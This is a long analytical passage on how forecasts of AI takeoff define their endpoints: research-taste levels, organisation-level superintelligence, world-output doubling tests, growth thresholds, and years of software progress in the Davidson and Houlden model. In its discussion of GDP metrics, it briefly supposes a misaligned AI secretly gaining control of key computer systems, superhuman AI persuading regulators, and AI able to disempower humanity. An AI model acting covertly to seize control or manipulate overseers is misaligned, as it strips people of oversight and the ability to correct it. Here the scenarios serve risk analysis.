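Other measures in the model don't provide an independent check because the modellers tied them to effective compute. AI's research taste, counted in SDs, rises by a constant amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute. In the summer update, the modellers also assumed that each order of magnitude adds a constant number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. "Twice the gap" therefore gives the same endpoint in SDs, index points or orders of magnitude. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

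### Whether 9 SDs means anything

After the model came out, one reader questioned whether it was valid to extend research taste this far. He had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the human median would find research ideas 50 times as good. The modellers replied by citing a survey in which 12 people had estimated how much researchers differ. If the rule held, each SD would multiply taste by about the same factor near the top of the range as across the whole upper half. The answers fitted this well, as the ratio of the two factors was 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100, where 1 would be a perfect match.

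The modellers advised great caution with these results because they came from so few people. Even a large survey of this kind would support the rule only up to the best human researcher, at about 3 SDs. No human researcher falls in the remaining 6 SDs, two-thirds of the distance from the median to the endpoint, so a survey could not cover that range. The number 9.3 is well defined, given a bell curve and a reference group, but any account of what an AI at that level could do is an extrapolation.

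Better data on the human part of the range are starting to appear. Lifland told AXRP that little public research had studied how quickly AI's research taste improves. He and his colleagues had estimated it from how quickly AI moved through the human range at other skills. He suggested testing whether AI can predict the results of experiments. P-Zero Research, a new Australian organisation, has since run an evaluation of research taste. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that P-Zero's preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers.

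Partly because of this work, Lifland raised his estimate of the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, was already using 4, and a third chose 4.35. The rule cubes this multiplier, so at 9.3 SDs research taste is 64 times the median with a multiplier of 4 and 82 times with 4.35, up from 51 times with 3.7. The definition of the endpoint has not changed, but the AI that meets it is now up to 60% better at choosing experiments than the one Lifland described in 2025.

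### From AI research to everything else

TED-AI and ASI concern virtually all cognitive work, but the model simulates only AI research. It does not separately model how AI improves at contract law or financial planning. Instead, whoever runs the model chooses how far AI's research taste must advance beyond the SAR level before it counts as a TED-AI, measured in multiples of the gap between a median and a top human researcher. Setting this distance at two gaps assumes that AI matches the top experts in every field only when it is already a SIAR.

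The AI Futures Project describes this step from research ability to general ability as "very rough", and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. An AI far better than any human at AI research might quickly train itself in other fields, and general ability would follow closely. But some fields offer little data and slow feedback, and both tests must be met in 95% of remote jobs, so AI's weaker subjects could delay general ability by years. A duration that ends at SIAR rests on fewer guesses than one that ends at ASI, so where a forecast gives both, the SIAR figure is the better guide to what the model implies.

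Lifland expects the step from TED-AI to ASI to take some time, especially without a rapid feedback loop in software. A forecast that ends when AI equals the top experts is therefore not a forecast of superintelligence as he defines it, even though an AI that equalled the top expert in every field would already outclass any single person.

### Superintelligence measured against organisations

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts, rather than just the best individual, on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

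The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the bar would rise whenever people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, and then no AI could outperform them. Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results. They rejected it partly because people with access to powerful AI might keep improving the results for a long time, which would put the bar much higher.

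They do not set an exact threshold. They base their definitions on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Intelligence on this measure is a continuum, and their argument requires only a large difference between AGI and ASI. Leaving out an exact threshold avoids having to decide what "twice the gap" means, but makes it harder to say when ASI has been reached.

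The two groups use the same names for different levels. A TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project treats as AGI, is well above the DeepMind group's AGI. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. A duration "from AGI to ASI" would therefore start earlier under the DeepMind group's definitions and end at a different event.

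The endpoints differ most in how they treat copies. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If a company had a TED-AI and enough chips to run a million copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, the copies would do 10 million expert-years of work in a year. An organisation of 30,000 experts does 300,000 expert-years in a decade. The copies could waste 97% of their effort on duplication and poor coordination and still match that in one year, without any copy being better than the best human expert.

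On single problems, AI has already achieved things that whole fields had not. *From AGI to ASI* cites, among other examples, OpenAI's proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. Such results are expensive for today's AI and take a lot of computing power. The definition requires them on virtually all tasks, which is much harder. Some problems don't divide into parts, and a million copies of one system may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues also let the human side rely on its best individual wherever that works better than a group, so on those tasks having many copies would not be enough by itself.

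Copying an AI doesn't raise its score on the AI Futures Project's measure. A million copies of an AI with the research taste of the best researcher in a thousand still have that same taste. They can run more experiments if there are enough chips, but they don't choose better ones. The definition of a SIAR also limits it to the same share of the company's computing power as a SAR, so a company can't make its AI qualify by running it on more of its chips. The line between more computing and better taste is still somewhat blurry, because an AI could use its share to generate many ideas and keep the best one. Copies could also do the research that leads to a better AI, but that AI would have to meet the test itself, and the model is meant to forecast how long it takes to develop.

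AI could therefore pass the organisation-level bar first, if chips were plentiful and progress in individual ability had slowed. It could also pass the individual-level bar first, if each copy needed so many chips that only a few could run. An AI at 9.3 SDs would be far beyond any human researcher, but a few copies might well get less done than tens of thousands of experts. Converting a duration from one endpoint to the other requires estimating how many copies would run, how fast they would run and how much effort they would lose to coordination.

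## Endpoints defined by economic or technological growth

A forecaster can also time takeoff by its economic effects, without comparing AI with people. The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson favours GWP as a measure of impact because it tends to rise with military power, technological progress and total productive capacity. He expects growth to stay steady or slow without advanced AI or a comparable breakthrough, so if growth accelerates with no other obvious cause, AI is probably responsible.

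### Doubling times and growth rates

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that could make it grow by 100%.

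The test needs a rule about whether the two doublings can overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), takes the test to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. This seems to be the only workable reading, because if the intervals could overlap, a four-year interval that ended just before the one-year doubling finished would contain most of that doubling, and almost every takeoff would count as slow.

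Davidson turns the test into a ratio, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the next. For example, doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. By this standard the Industrial Revolution was not fast, because Davidson's doubling times for world output (539 years around 1500, 223 around 1820, 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913) give no ratio above 3. AI Impacts looked for earlier periods abrupt enough to fail Christiano's test, and the most likely candidates include 10,000 BC to 4,000 BC, when farming began. For the transition to advanced AI, Davidson's best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He also gives more than a 20% chance of a ratio above 8.

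His other growth measure is the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth has recently been about 3%, and its five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974, so 5% would be a sign of something unusual. He expects people to struggle to keep up with events once growth reaches 20%. Unlike a ratio, this measure gives a duration in years, but its two rates are more arbitrary.

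Many discussions of AI and the economy use a higher threshold, "explosive growth" of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson used this threshold in a 2021 report on whether AI could cause such growth. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, so growth can be explosive well before output doubles in a single year.

The growth rates in Davidson's takeoff reports are instantaneous, as he notes in his summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An instantaneous rate *g* multiplies output by e^*g* over a year, so his 3% is almost the same as ordinary annual growth of 3%, but his 30% is equivalent to annual growth of 35%, and his 100% to 172%.

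### How the tests can disagree

Suppose world output starts at 100 and grows as follows.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% | 100% |
| Output at end of year | 105 | 111 | 119 | 129 | 141 | 158 | 181 | 210 | 247 | 297 | 593 |

This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though growth takes nine years to rise from 5% to 20%. Output first doubles within a year in year 11, and in the four years before that it rises by only 87%, from 158 to 297, short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires.

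Davidson's ratios between successive doubling times depend on where the count begins. If we count forward from the start of year 1 and assume growth stays at 100% after year 11, the first three doublings take 7.7, 2.7 and 1 years. Both ratios are about 2.8, which falls between his slow and fast categories. If we count backward from the start of year 11, the previous doubling took 4.6 years and the next takes 1, so the ratio is 4.6 and the takeoff is fast.

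The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If growth rose from 5% to 20% in one year, stayed there for four years and then reached 100%, Davidson's duration would be only one year. But four years of 20% growth would multiply output by 2.07, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test.

A forecast that gives only the number of years between 5% and 20% growth therefore doesn't establish whether takeoff is "slow" in Christiano's sense, and a forecast of slow takeoff doesn't imply any particular number of years. Converting either forecast into the other requires the whole path of output.

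The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the possibility that AI could improve gradually for years but have little effect on the economy until it was nearly transformative, so that gradual technical progress showed up as a sudden change in output. A commenter replied with a calculation that assumes AI can fully substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, which took the total from about 1 to 2. With a little growth in human output, total output doubles over those four years, before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

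The same reasoning works for other speeds. If AI output multiplies by *r* each year and human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 1/(*r* − 2). At *r* = 3 this is 1, as in the commenter's example. At *r* = 10 it is 1/8, so total output has risen by about 12% before the economy starts to double within a year, and the takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. Under these assumptions, readers can convert a forecast of AI output into a result on Christiano's test.

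### From automation to growth

Davidson's model allows a more useful conversion because it calculates both automation and world output. A simplified version of its equation for output is

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI in the economy, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. AI adds 0.5 × f × g to the growth rate, where g is the growth rate of C. If g is 100%, AI adds 30 percentage points once it has automated 60% of tasks. Growth would therefore become explosive well before full automation, although Davidson expects bottlenecks to raise the share of tasks that AI must automate first.

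The share that must be automated to reach a given growth threshold also depends on how fast compute grows. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later rerun of the full model, raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. This and one other change to the model moved full automation to around 2030. If the compute running AI in the economy also grew 12-fold a year, *g* would be about 250%, and AI would add 30 percentage points to growth at only 24% automation.

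For the full model, Davidson reports how fast output is doubling at several points before AI can automate every cognitive task. The last column below converts his figures into annual growth.

| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of output | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Davidson took the median of his 10,000 simulations separately at each point, so the 8.4 and the 0.7 may come from different simulations. He also doesn't specify how he calculates a doubling time, which could be the time output would take to double at its current growth rate, the time the next doubling actually takes, or the time the last one took. These can differ a lot when growth is accelerating.

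The main result holds under all three definitions. One year before full automation, the median doubling time for output is 0.7 years. If growth doesn't slow in the final months, then in at least half of the simulations output either has just doubled in less than a year or will do so before full automation. A forecaster who stopped timing at the first one-year doubling would therefore usually report a shorter takeoff than one who waited for full automation, even if both used this model and the same starting point.

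In these medians, explosive growth begins a little over two years before full automation. Interpolating between the medians puts 5% growth about eight years before full automation and 20% growth about three years before, so Davidson's growth measure would give a takeoff of roughly five years. His automation measure gives a median of 2.9 years. The two periods hardly overlap, because growth reaches 20% at about the time AI can take over 20% of tasks. This comparison is approximate because the medians come from different simulations, but it suggests that the two durations mostly describe different stages of the same takeoff.

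*Monte Carlo analysis*, the online results of the simulations, puts the probability of a slow takeoff at 74%. If "slow" has Christiano's meaning there, the model's takeoff is probably slow when measured by output, but most people would call the same takeoff fast when measured by automation.

### Delays and bottlenecks

The model leaves out delays in putting AI to use, and Davidson says this strongly suggests that its growth rates are too high. His three-year estimate is for what AI is *able* to do. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he expects AI to take about ten years to go from *actually* doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, if it remains under human control. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and people would be cautious about handing decisions to AI.

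Delays of this length could reverse the order of events in the table. AI could become able to do every cognitive task while output was still growing by 5% or 10% a year, and the first one-year doubling might come years later. But developers might hold back their AI until it was superhuman and then deploy it very quickly, or superhuman AI might persuade regulators to remove the barriers. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity.

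Physical bottlenecks could also hold growth back, even with no delay in deployment. Building a house takes materials and equipment, which more planning can't replace. Davidson estimates that if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold, though his summary gives a limit of about sixfold.

The simplified equation above has no such limit, but a standard extension of it does. Suppose

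Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that capital and cognitive labour are poor substitutes for each other. Set K and C to 1 at the start, so that Y is also 1. If ρ is −0.5, output rises as follows when C grows and K does not.

| Cognitive labour | Output |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times |

If ρ is −0.4, the limit rises to 5.7, so a small change in this assumption could explain the difference between Davidson's two figures. His evidence for the strength of these bottlenecks is weak, and he describes the estimate behind the sixfold figure as a "wild guess".

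This matters for any endpoint based on a growth rate. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so if AI caused it within two years, growth would reach the 20%, 30% and 100% thresholds. Growth could then fall back until the world built more capital or invented better technology. A forecast that ends when growth first reaches 30% might therefore mark a temporary surge. Requiring the rate to last for several years would be more informative. AI could also become vastly more capable with little visible effect on output. Between the second and third rows of the table, ten times the cognitive labour adds only 14% to output.

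In Davidson's simulations, output can exceed the limit because capital and general productivity keep growing. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the modeller sets the pace of productivity growth as an input. AI improves chips and AI software in the model, but it doesn't speed up other research. This omission makes growth too slow, though the model also leaves out deployment delays, which makes growth too fast. Davidson thinks AI's effect on other research would initially matter less than its direct effect on producing goods and services.

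### Whether full automation implies explosive growth

According to Davidson, economic growth models strongly tend to predict much faster growth if AI automates both production and research. Firms can now build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If AI and robots could do all the work, firms could use their output to build more workers, and growth could then be limited mainly by how fast they could build them. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%. If AI also produced new ideas, each round of investment would yield more than the last. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find, in a review of growth theory, that most models predict faster growth if AI replaces labour, and a further increase if it speeds up research.

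In these models, growth can become explosive only if no essential input stays scarce. Land, energy or the tasks that still need humans could each limit it. Full automation here includes physical work, whereas Davidson's 100% figure covers only cognitive tasks. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that many experts doubt Davidson's 30% figure, although they broadly agree that human-level AI would have a large economic effect.

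Models also differ in how they convert automation into growth. In *GATE*, firms face extra costs when they quickly expand their stock of chips and other capital, and users can include a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Reviewing the model in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and argued that its assumptions effectively left out AI that is faster or better than people. The table of doubling times therefore applies only within Davidson's model and can't be used to convert forecasts from other models.

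### The case against GDP

Kokotajlo argues that forecasters shouldn't define takeoff by economic growth. He is mainly concerned with the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome from AI. This could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thinks it will probably come before. If a misaligned AI secretly gained control of key computer systems while the economy was growing by 4% a year, a forecast that measured takeoff from 5% to 20% growth would treat takeoff as not yet begun.

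In the discussion under his post, one participant draws an analogy to the historical takeoff in world output. The participant argues that an observer might first have noticed the takeoff around 1700, after the point of no return had passed. In the participant's sped-up modern version, United States output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, and the observer would not suspect that the economy had entered a new period of growth until the end of the second doubling.

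GDP also depends on how statisticians combine different goods. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves other prices alone. The same basket of goods then costs 55% as much, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If that half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the money would buy only about twice as much. A thousandfold difference in AI's effect on those prices would barely change the total.

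Davidson accepts much of this. He warns that economic signs may appear long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities, and he thinks it very important to track capabilities directly when they diverge from GDP. He therefore emphasizes capability measures more, but also reports GDP measures. He trusts his capability forecasts more because forecasting impact requires the same assumptions plus others about regulation, equipment and adoption. But anyone can check whether world output has doubled, while Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure and may turn out to be a concept that exists only in a growth model.

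Reporting both a GDP endpoint and a capability endpoint is better practice, especially when both come from the same simulation. Readers can then see how far apart the two are under one set of assumptions, which they can't work out by comparing one group's GDP forecast with another's capability forecast.

### Progress in physical technology

In 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a different measure on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She takes the average pace of progress over roughly the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would happen in each calendar year after that.

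On the fast view Cotra describes, AI that automates AI research improves itself to an extreme level within months. Physical technology barely changes in those months, but the resulting AI then takes only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself this quickly until it has also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. Physical technology therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI's extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, because they think automating research would speed it up modestly or only keep progress from slowing down.

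This measure avoids some of the problems with GDP. It doesn't depend on consumer prices or on how quickly offices and hospitals adopt AI, and a new material counts even if nobody has sold it yet. It also relates more directly to some of the reasons people care about takeoff. If technology advanced by 400 years in each calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI could be 200 years ahead in weapons. At twice the old pace of progress, the same lead would put it one year ahead.

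Defining the endpoint by physical technology doesn't answer Kokotajlo's main objection. On the fast view, AI becomes far superhuman before physical technology changes much, so the point of no return could still pass unnoticed. The need to run experiments and build factories can also slow physical technology, much as scarce capital limits output.

Measuring the pace would be difficult too. If batteries had improved by 5% a year, a 63% improvement in one year would count as ten years of progress. But if materials science made only a year's worth of progress in that time, the average would depend on how the fields were weighted. Some of the technologies Cotra mentions, such as molecular nanotechnology, have hardly any past progress to compare with.

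Cotra offers her measure as a way to describe disagreements and doesn't fix a level at which takeoff ends. To get a duration from it, a forecaster would have to choose an endpoint, such as the first year with 10 years of progress or the first with 100. These two endpoints might be weeks apart on the fast view and years apart on the slow view.

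## Forecasts stated as effective compute or years of progress

Cotra counts years of progress in physical technology, while Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count years of progress in AI itself. They estimate how much progress could happen in one year or four months, without setting a level at which AI becomes superintelligent. They give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

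A "year of progress" is the average yearly improvement in AI between 2020 and 2024 from added computing power and better software combined. For scale, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 came three years after ChatGPT.

### What goes into the model

The model starts when an AI company deploys ASARA, Davidson and Houlden's name for AI that fully automates AI research. They assume the company has 30 AI copies for each human researcher, each as able as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. After that the company gets no more chips, so all further progress has to come from software, which here means algorithms, training data and everything else except computing power. Nobody pauses the work to check that the AI is safe. Better software provides more AI labour, which improves the software further.

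Davidson and Houlden run the model many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progress is just after ASARA arrives than it was from 2020 to 2024. Three ways of surveying AI researchers gave estimates of 10, 21 and 28, and a simple economic calculation gave 15. In that calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share the same chips. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies the speed by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because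 they expect weaker AI to have found the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

The second input, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimates *r* at 1.4. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because better training methods also make AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep running more experiments, and to 1.7 because its researchers would no longer get ever-larger machines that make new methods possible. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software matures.

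Several of these steps rest on judgement, and a different judgement at any of them could have moved the median to the other side of 1. According to the forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree about this kind of takeoff mainly because the evidence is weak, and existing estimates rely on flawed data and models.

The third input, *p*, measures how much extra labour helps. If the amount of labour doubled overnight, progress would become 2^*p* times as fast, or 23% faster at the median *p*.

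### The update rule

Let D be the time software takes to double, and N the number of doublings between ASARA and the limits of software. The whole simulation consists of repeating four steps:

1. Software doubles.
2. The clock moves forward by D.
3. D changes to D × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
4. *r* falls by *r*₀/N, where *r*₀ is its starting value.

The third step combines two opposing effects. Doubling software doubles AI labour, which multiplies the pace by 2^*p*. But the next improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^(*p*/*r*). At the median values these factors are 1.23 and 1.19, so the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. The fourth step lowers *r* to zero at the limits of software, so even a takeoff that accelerates at first must eventually slow.

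The rule also assumes that extra research labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though with diminishing returns. If labour is a poorer substitute for chips than this, progress could stall long before software reaches its limits.

A simpler calculation, with the speed-up fixed at eight times, shows where the numbers come from. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software. Without new chips, software must supply all of it, so three years of total progress require six years of software progress. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or 24 times in six years. At eight times the speed, each doubling takes about 11 days, and 24 doublings take nine months.

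The next table instead uses the four-step rule, with every input except *r* at its median. The three values of *r* come from Davidson and Houlden's illustrations.

| Starting value of *r* | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 12 years |
| 1.2 | about 7 months |
| 2.4 | about 3 months |

Halving *r* from its median lengthens the time from seven months to 12 years. The longer figure shows only that software alone would be contributing very little. It isn't a realistic forecast, because the company would surely buy more chips in that time.

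### Reading the results as durations

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants of the model. One adds the time needed to retrain AI systems as progress speeds up. The other starts before ASARA and gradually increases AI's contribution to research over five years.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
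| With retraining time | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Retraining makes little difference, partly because the initial speed-up already allows for training time. Gradual automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden suspect that this is because they changed the inputs. The gradual version starts when software is less advanced, so they gave it a higher *r* and more distant limits. In a later discussion, Davidson said that with unchanged inputs, the gradual version would give a slower takeoff than the main one.

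Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires software to progress 60 times as fast as it used to, on average. The highest initial speed-up in the range is 32, so in the simulations that reach that average, software progress must accelerate a good deal after ASARA arrives.

These results can be converted into durations. A 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year is also a 57% chance that three years of progress take a year or less. Since the chance for four months is 41%, the median duration is between four months and a year. However, the window can fall anywhere in a simulation, so the year with the most progress may not be the first year after ASARA.

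Ten years of progress has no similarly convenient median, because some simulations never reach it. The distance to the limits of software is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 OOMs, which Davidson and Houlden treat as 6 to 16 years of progress. In 40% of simulations, the limit is therefore less than ten years of progress away, and software improvements alone never get that far, however long the simulation runs.

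In reply to a reader, Davidson estimated that growing compute could make the slow later part of the takeoff two or three times as fast, but would not add much to the total progress within a year. The AI Futures Project says one advantage of its model over Davidson and Houlden's is that it can include compute growth.

### Two units for the same progress

The 24 doublings in the hand calculation multiply software by 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which is 7.2 OOMs. But Davidson and Houlden also describe three years of progress as a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is 3 OOMs. Someone who mistook the 7.2 OOMs for effective compute would conclude that AI had made seven years of progress instead of three.

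The difference arises because the model measures software in parallel workers. Software doubles when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Without new chips, effective compute grows only with training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of parallel workers, since a company can use the gain to train a more capable AI, which helps more than extra copies of the old one. The 24 doublings of workers are therefore 12 doublings of training efficiency, or 3.6 OOMs.

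The rest of the gap comes from rounding. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. If software accounts for half of progress, effective compute must grow 16-fold a year. They round this to tenfold, which turns 3.6 OOMs into 3.

They chose parallel workers because their feedback loop depends on how much research labour each improvement adds. AI progress includes cheaper, faster and smarter systems, and the model has to measure all of these in one unit. The exchange rate of two is rough, as small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5. If the speed-up is constant, the rate doesn't affect the duration, because changing it moves the number of doublings and the time per doubling in opposite directions. But it does affect *r*. A rate of 1.7 would lower the median from 1.2 to about 1.0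 and a rate of 2.5 would raise it to 1.5, so the rate partly determines whether progress accelerates at all.

As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* from gains in running efficiency alone, which avoids the exchange rate. They got a value between 1 and 2 and concluded that acceleration was still fairly likely. But this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments that took their main figure from 4 to 1.2. Applying the same adjustments would reduce the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6, which gives much weaker support for acceleration.

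The AI Futures Project objects to using parallel workers as the unit, calling them "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". A reader of Davidson and Houlden's work made the objection more concrete, suggesting that a few months into takeoff, the best AI researchers might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could match by working in parallel for a month. In that case, the best researchers' ability could not be converted into a number of parallel workers.

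Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from cleverer AI, and that no crowd of average people could replace a genius. His method instead compares small gains in ability with increases in the number of researchers. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation (SD) better than average is worth three average researchers, and that either raising ability by one SD or tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further SD multiplies the pace by 1.5. The model treats ever more copies as useful, which would be absurd for literal copies, but he hopes this error roughly cancels the error of converting cleverness into copies.

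This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it assumes that greater ability continues to bring benefits at the same rate far beyond the human range. The AI Futures Model makes a very similar assumption about research taste. Taste is easier to picture than millions of imaginary workers, and researchers can test it directly, but using it still requires extrapolating beyond the human range.

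### Whose year of progress?

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt equates a year of recent progress with about a 15-fold increase in effective compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). His median forecast for the first year after AI fully automates AI research is 6 OOMs of software progress, which he counts as about five years. At Davidson and Houlden's lower rate of tenfold per year, the same 6 OOMs would count as six years.

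Counting a year of progress as a 15-fold increase instead of a tenfold one matters more for their ten-year result. Ten years of progress would then take 11.8 OOMs instead of 10. Only 42% of their range for the limits of software is at or above 11.8 OOMs, compared with 60% for 10 OOMs.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use another unit, the "GPT-sized" jump, which is an improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They equate each jump with 3 OOMs of effective compute, which is three years of progress by Davidson and Houlden's measure or two and a half by Greenblatt's.

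Greenblatt also specifies that a year of progress assumes growing inputs. AI companies have sustained their recent pace by using more chips and more researchers every year, so five years of progress means what they would have produced in five more years of such growth. They would produce less in five years with inputs frozen at today's level.

The choice of baseline years can also change the number. Once AI speeds up its own development, a recent year contains more progress than an earlier one, and Redwood Research warns that forecasters who ignore this will count the same acceleration twice. If software progress had already reached 1.5 times its 2020–2024 pace when ASARA arrived, Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up would be only a 5.3-fold speed-up over the pace just before ASARA.

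A new approach to AI could make effective compute unusable as a unit. Effective compute measures how much more training the old methods would need to match a new model, and it is infinite if no amount would be enough. Davidson and Houlden say that 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift, and they consider the shift more likely. After such a shift, "30 years" would be a rough comparison rather than a measurement.

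### How far software could improve

The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two parts, using human learning as the halfway point. They suppose that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. AI would then need to improve by about 4 OOMs to learn as efficiently as a person, and they widen this estimate to between 2 and 6.

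For the second part, they list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
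| Fundamentally better learning methods | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures together gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high figures gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 looked extreme and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the two parts gives the range of 6 to 16 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of about 13 OOMs falls within that range, but it comes from an overlapping group of researchers.

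One critic asked why fundamentally better learning methods should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million times. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The critic saw no evidence in the work about how far software could improve, and worried that the simulations and formal mathematics would lead readers to overestimate the support for the forecast.

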